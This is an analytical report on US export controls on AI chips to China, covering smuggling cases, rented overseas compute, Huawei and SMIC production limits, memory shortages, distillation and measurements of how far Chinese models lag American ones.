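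On 8 December, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert technology to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to go on to China (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). The other two defendants, one of them a co-founder of Super Micro, already faced charges from March. Prosecutors said some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. They did not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part, and the charges are still unproven.

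The new indictment supports the claim that chips bought for Megaspeed reached China, but it may lower estimates of how many chips reached China in total. In April, Epoch AI counted the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases separately because they seemed to involve different companies. If some servers were part of both cases, Epoch AI counted them twice.

Enforcement mostly has to happen before chips enter China, where selling them is legal, and it depends on governments with different laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud over server purchases. Its home ministry complained that it had repeatedly asked American officials for help getting information from Super Micro and had received little. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia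 AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. If each held eight chips, a common design, the case involves about 7,300 chips, or between 1% and 2% of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved.

### Chips in other countries

The largest source in Zakaria's table is also the least certain. He started with known projects, such as a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor and others that Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia. He gave each a plausible range and multiplied the result to allow for unreported projects. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none gave a figure.

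Most of this use was legal, because the chips never went to China and their owners were not Chinese. An owner had to check its customers against sanctions lists and avoid prohibited uses, such as military ones, but generally did not need a licence to rent to an ordinary Chinese technology company.

BIS's November 2026 rule considerably restricts Chinese companies' access to rented computing power but doesn't end it. Exporters need a licence only if they know that a data centre will supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than about 758 H100s provide, so smaller rentals don't trigger the requirement. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to affect Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

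The threshold is low compared with what Chinese companies use. To stay under it, they would have to spread a million H100 equivalents across more than 1,300 separate, unlinked data centres. The rule could therefore remove much of China's largest source of computing power if BIS enforces it and refuses most licences. It will change little if BIS grants licences freely or if exporters can plausibly say they didn't know who the customers were.

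Chinese companies would also have many other cloud providers to try. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Zakaria's figure for China would be about 11% of that.

The delay in sending data over long distances does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, though Zakaria doubts they can for that reason. During training, the chips in Johor exchange data mainly with one another, and a company in Beijing only has to send the instructions and collect the finished model. A reader of his article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Those limits would restrict some kinds of training but not most work on public text.

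### What limits chipmaking in China

Chips designed by Huawei supply about three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in Zakaria's count. Chips designed by Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller companies supply the rest. Huawei relies heavily on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make its newest chips.

**Equipment.** A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors fit on each square millimetre. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the United States and its allies keep from China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. In a study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. It expects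 TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead until 2030.

**The share of working chips.** Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one:

**Share of working dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)**

If a process leaves an average of one fatal defect per 500 square millimetres, about 26% of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45% of dies measuring 400. Huawei reduced its die size by almost exactly this much between its 910C chip of 2025 and its Ascend 950 of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more working chips from SMIC. According to an Asia Society article, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips. If the cost figure is per wafer, each working SMIC chip costs more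 than four times as much as one of TSMC's.

Low yields raise the price of Chinese chips but probably don't set the limit on how many Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them.

**High-bandwidth memory.** A processor die is of limited use without fast memory beside it, and China makes very little of this memory. Before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. Analysts expect that number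 to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Huawei's product range reflects the shortage. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, half use slower, ordinary memory. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Many of the 910Cs that Huawei sold in 2025 contained processor dies made by TSMC. The "chips made by Chinese companies" in Zakaria's table therefore include many foreign-made parts that Huawei cannot count on getting again.

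### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI's forecasts for 2028 assume that Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Those for 2026 include all its sources.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
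| H100 equivalents, 2028 | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| Memory bandwidth shipped, 2028 (in H100s) | 2.8 million | About 88 million | 3% |

On these figures, Huawei's output would hardly grow between 2026 and 2028, because new Chinese memory would mostly replace the exhausted foreign stockpile. Huawei could produce more if it kept selling chips with ordinary memory or if smuggling increased. But even ten times its domestic memory supply would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

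The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result with more generous assumptions about production volume. Even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, it would produce only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia. Since Nvidia's output in 2026 exceeds everything the industry sold in earlier years, China's share of the world total can shrink while its supply grows.

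Claims about the performance of individual Huawei chips depend on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates the 950 series at half the H100's speed. Both claims are defensible because the 950 performs about two quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and the H100 performs about as many on 8-bit numbers. The 950 is therefore roughly as fast as an H100 for a developer whose model works well in 4 bits, but half as fast for one who needs 8 bits.

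In 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's 950 is slower than its older 910C, which Zakaria counts as 0.77 of an H100. Huawei gave up speed when it moved to smaller dies from SMIC. Nvidia's current B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory speed. The 950DT, the version with high-bandwidth memory, reads from memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, half the rate of Nvidia's B300. If it costs about half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets about the same memory speed per dollar from either company. Huawei also joins its chips into much larger systems. It planned to ship one with 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's fastest network links 72. But distant chips in a system that large may have to communicate over congested shared connections, so the system's performance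 depends heavily on software, where Huawei is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on hand, failed to complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Whether controls sped up China's chip industry

Many critics of the controls, including Jensen Huang, say the controls have given Huawei business it could not have won by itself. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips must buy other chips, and the seller can use their money and the faults they find to improve its products. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, and that Bernstein analysts think Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips could improve Huawei's software as American developers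 improved Nvidia's, though it says this has barely begun.

Chinese officials have added to that demand by restricting imports of the H20 and letting in the H200 only slowly. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* suggests that officials may have delayed import licences partly to give domestic suppliers time. It also says that real competition is emerging in chips for running finished models.

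The Asia Society article replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, much of it wasted. On this view, Beijing would have supported Huawei even without US controls. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly expects Beijing to keep up demand for domestic chips through purchasing rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, whatever Washington does.

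The 2014 date is not enough to support the reply. Beijing wanted Chinese chips before 2022, but Chinese companies still bought Nvidia's whenever they could, including nearly 200,000 A100s. American controls gave those companies their own reason to want a domestic supplier, since a letter from Washington could cut off American chips overnight. The controls may also have made Beijing more willing to discourage the use of American chips. If so, they are partly responsible for that discouragement, and we cannot assume it would have happened without them.

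The stronger reply is that supply limits Huawei's output. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei's production to fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak. When a company already sells everything it can make, more customers do little to raise its output in the short term, although higher profits can pay for research and new factories. Huawei lacks enough chipmaking equipment and memory, and American controls restrict both. The controls on finished chips push customers towards Huawei, while the controls on equipment and memory keep it from making enough chips for them. So far the supply limits seem to affect output more than the added demand does, but the added demand may matter more for software and for investment that has yet to produce anything.

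Letting Nvidia sell more would therefore mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Huawei's chips, at least until Chinese memory production catches up. After that, Nvidia's sales could take significant business from Huawei, if Beijing allowed them.

A fair comparison with a world without controls would have to separate the effects of these policies. It would estimate what Huawei would have made if Chinese companies could have bought any Nvidia chip, and what it would have made if SMIC and CXMT could also have bought any chipmaking machine. Both estimates would start from the growth of Chinese chip investment and output before 2022 and allow for the AI boom, which raised demand for chips everywhere. Chinese industries that received similar subsidies but faced no American controls could show how much state money achieves alone. The comparison would exclude chips that contain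 TSMC dies or Korean memory, because they are weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

It would also have to measure total computing power as well as domestic production, since the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without controls China would have bought 3 million H100 equivalents from abroad and made 500,000, while with them it bought 1 million and made 900,000. The controls would have raised China's chip production by 80% but cut the total computing power it obtained by 46%. Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate of the real numbers.

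## Whether Chinese AI models have been slowed

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for denying China advanced chips. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly backed export controls. Anthropic argues that most of the improvement in AI models over the past decade came from using more computing power. Skilled researchers, data and better methods matter too, but a developer without enough chips cannot make full use of them. More chips also lead to better methods, because researchers find those methods by running experiments. AI models now do part of this research, so a company with more chips can put more automated researchers to work on its next model. Anthropic expects a lead in chips to grow into a lasting lead in AI.

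Feith told senators much the same in June 2026. He granted that China has world-class engineers and plenty of energy, but he expected computing power to decide the contest because the best AI increasingly benefits from scale. He also took Chinese companies' complaints about shortages and their efforts to smuggle chips as signs that the controls were working.

Supporters of export controls think even a short lead matters. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

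Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its beliefs as dogma and ignoring contrary evidence. There is good evidence that more computing power produces better models, but the claim that the advantage will compound is still a forecast.

### Doing more with less

Sceptics say that the shortage taught Chinese developers to get more out of each chip. Their favourite example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, released in July 2026. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Yet early assessments put K3 level with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until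 June, though behind Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 in one set of coding tests and cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought the model showed the limits of chip controls.

A single launch is weak evidence of efficiency if the amount of computing power that went into the model is unknown. Epoch AI has estimated this amount for several earlier models and scored each on an index that combines many tests.

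| Model | Released | Operations used in training | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

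Alibaba trained its model with less than a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4, and the model scored about 19 points higher. It also outscored gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained with about as much computation as Alibaba used. The margins of error overlap slightly, and gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best model, but at this scale Alibaba seems to have been at least as efficient as OpenAI.

OpenAI had become much more efficient too, since gpt-oss-120b also beat GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the computation. When a Chinese developer publishes a better method, an American company can use it on far more chips. A shortage of chips might still help if it makes engineers look for savings that a richer company would not look for, but only until competitors copy them. Chinese start-ups are also short of money, so they would have had a reason to economise even without export controls.

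### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in time:

**Lag = date of the Chinese model − date when an American model first reached the same score**

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI used its own index and repeated the calculation for each day, treating scores within one point as equal. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

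| Source | Chinese model | Lag | Date of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available each day | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | From 2023, with models up to December 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | April 2026 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | 95 days | When its weights came out, summer 2026 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | When its weights came out, 4 November 2026 |
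| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model appears, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month. Measuring only on release days would make Chinese companies look closer than they usually are. But Raschka counts from the day a model's weights became public. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so counting from the release would shorten its lag by up to 11 days. Raschka also leaves out closed Chinese models, and a strong one would narrow the gap.

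Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI uses a statistical method developed for school exams, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together, using 35 models and 16 sets of tests. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are roughly 13 times DeepSeek V4's.

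According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were two months old. CAISI found a longer lag, partly because it included tests that developers could not have seen. V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, but both scored 96% on one public set of maths problems.

*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 sets of tests. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the answers by accident, so private tests are the better guide. If Raschka's index relies mostly on public tests, it probably understates the lags.

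Chinese models are further behind in some subjects than in others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Opinion has shifted with each new release. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

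Measurements show no clear sign that the American lead is growing, as it should be if more chips were already compounding into faster research. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, were four months behind on average from January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each model can complete. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

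All these figures compare publicly available models. American companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with models they kept private, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. For military or research purposes, a private lead could matter more than the public one.

### Other reasons for a gap

The delay caused by export controls is the gap between American and Chinese models minus the gap that would have existed without the controls. If Chinese companies would have matched American ones had they been able to buy any chip, a three-month gap would be entirely due to the controls. But if a lack of money would have left them eight months behind anyway, an eight-month gap would mean the controls had caused no delay.

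Lack of capital is a serious rival explanation to export controls. Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, to both. Even Alibaba, one of the largest investors, planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, half of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a single quarter of 2026.

American export controls do not stop Amazon from buying chips. Its open-weight model, Ergo, led the American open-weight models on 3 December but was 177 days behind the best closed ones, according to Raschka. That is almost twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi, but a company can trail by six months even when export controls don't limit its access to chips.

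The history of the gap doesn't show whether the controls slowed Chinese developers either. The longest lag Epoch AI measured, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. For the first part of that period, Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800. The gap later narrowed, even though the United States had tightened its thresholds. Chinese developers were also gaining experience and finding other ways to get chips, so the narrowing doesn't show that tighter controls helped them. Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, after the first controls, so it can't be used to compare the gap before and after they took effect.

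Controls also take time to work because companies keep using the chips they already have. Chinese companies bought roughly 198,000 A100s before the controls. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 of these chips could perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Kimi K2 Thinking in about 39 days. The old chips were therefore more than enough for the main training run of a leading Chinese model in 2025, although its developer, Moonshot, would also have needed chips for experiments.

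The largest American training runs require much more computation. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. All 198,000 A100s working together would need about 234 days for that. If training runs keep growing, controls that hardly affected Chinese models in 2023 could affect them much more later.

### Learning from American models

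Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a Chinese developer benefit from American computing power without obtaining any chips. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire said that distillation takes hundreds of thousands or millions of questions but replaces a significant share of an enormously expensive training process at almost no cost. American companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling those models.

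The White House and the three leading American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation on a massive scale. McGuire noted that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that Moonshot trained it on some of Claude's answers. But people post Claude's answers all over the internet, so Moonshot could have collected some of them without querying Claude.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds some indirect evidence. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder thought these results supported the distillation charge. Anthropic's public models block many requests about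 hacking, so a developer that copied their answers would learn much less about attacks than about ordinary programming. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot spent little effort on hacking.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, drew the opposite conclusion from K3's overall performance and argued that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part. In September, federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for their progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Neither side has shown how much worse K3 would be without any answers from American models in its training data.

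Distillation can hide some of the effect of chip controls by keeping Chinese models close to American ones despite a chip shortage. The shortage still matters because, as Anthropic points out, a developer needs a fair amount of computing power to distil a model effectively. A company that relied on copying would also remain behind, because the original has to be built first.

### Building a model and serving its users

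A developer trains a model once but needs computing power every time someone uses it. Export controls can therefore leave a company with enough chips to train a good model but too few to serve everyone who wants to use it. According to the Asia Society article, the shortage of chips for serving users is the more important limit on Chinese companies' efforts to win customers abroad.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 5.6 terabytes, so one copy takes up the memory of 70 H100s. If Moonshot compressed each weight to half a byte, one copy would still need 18 H100s. Each copy also needs extra memory to keep track of users' conversations.

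Chinese AI companies appear to have struggled to meet demand. After Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM 4.7 in December 2025, it cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their previous level because its servers could not keep up. DeepSeek has frequent service problems. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3, according to *China's AI Race*, published by Interos, a company that sells supply-chain software. Any company can underestimate demand for a new product, but one with spare chips would have little reason to turn away paying customers.

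Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly named limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions, Feith told the Senate. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying controlled American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" impact. Both Feith and Anthropic favour tighter controls and chose statements that support their case. The executives have motives too, since a shortage gives them a convenient explanation for disappointing results, and complaining about it may persuade Beijing to allow more imports.

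These statements were also made during a global chip shortage, so some of the Chinese shortage would have existed without export controls. The controls made it worse by preventing Chinese companies from competing for the best chips even when they had the money.

There is less evidence about delayed releases. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei chips must have delayed it, but it is unclear by how much. A shortage of chips for users can also slow training, because a company has to choose between giving its chips to customers, who bring in money, and giving them to researchers, who improve the next model.

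Publishing a model's weights partly makes up for a developer's shortage of chips, because customers can run the model on their own. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s, and an American or Brazilian company can do the same regardless of how many chips DeepSeek has. But DeepSeek earns nothing directly from that use, so it has less to spend on the next model. Anthropic believes that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed, which would make their own chip supply matter more.

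### How long a delay the evidence supports

The gap measurements do not compare Chinese models with the ones the same companies would have built if they could have bought chips freely. A rough calculation can at least show what size of delay is plausible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Suppose that a Chinese developer's computing power grows at that pace both with and without controls, but from a lower level with them. Then:

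**Delay = doubling time × log₂(computing power without controls ÷ computing power with controls)**

If the controls halve the developer's computing power, the developer reaches any given level of computing power nine months late. Better methods shorten the delay by letting the developer do more with each chip. The last column assumes, for illustration, that efficiency also doubles every nine months, so useful computing power doubles every four and a half months.

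| Cut in computing power | Delay from chips alone | Delay if efficiency also doubles every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 5 months | 3 months |
| One half | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Three quarters | 18 months | 9 months |

The real cut is unknown, and a developer can protect its training runs by serving fewer users. Bogaart and colleagues also report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. By the same formula, a country with that much less computing power would be about 26 months behind. Chinese models are much closer than that, so a shortage of chips evidently delays models by less than the formula implies. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, learn from American models and concentrate their chips on a few important projects.

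The November 2026 rule on rented chips offers a better test. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, so they have more to lose from the rule than companies that train mostly in China. If BIS enforces the rule and the two companies' next models fall further behind American models than their Chinese competitors' models do, that would be good evidence that controls slow development. The test would need several releases from each company, because one late or disappointing model could have many causes.

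Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is the lead it thinks America could have by 2028 if the government stopped most smuggling, cut off foreign data centres and curbed distillation. It is not an estimate of what the controls have achieved so far.

For public models up to December 2026, the gaps of roughly two to eight months are a more useful guide. Chinese companies could have lost more time than that only if they would have overtaken American ones with unrestricted access to chips, which seems unlikely given their smaller budgets. The delay could be close to zero if money and experience explain the whole gap, but Chinese companies would hardly have bought smuggled chips and rented so many abroad if extra computing power did little for them. The most reasonable estimate is a delay of a few months, and the present evidence supports at most about eight.
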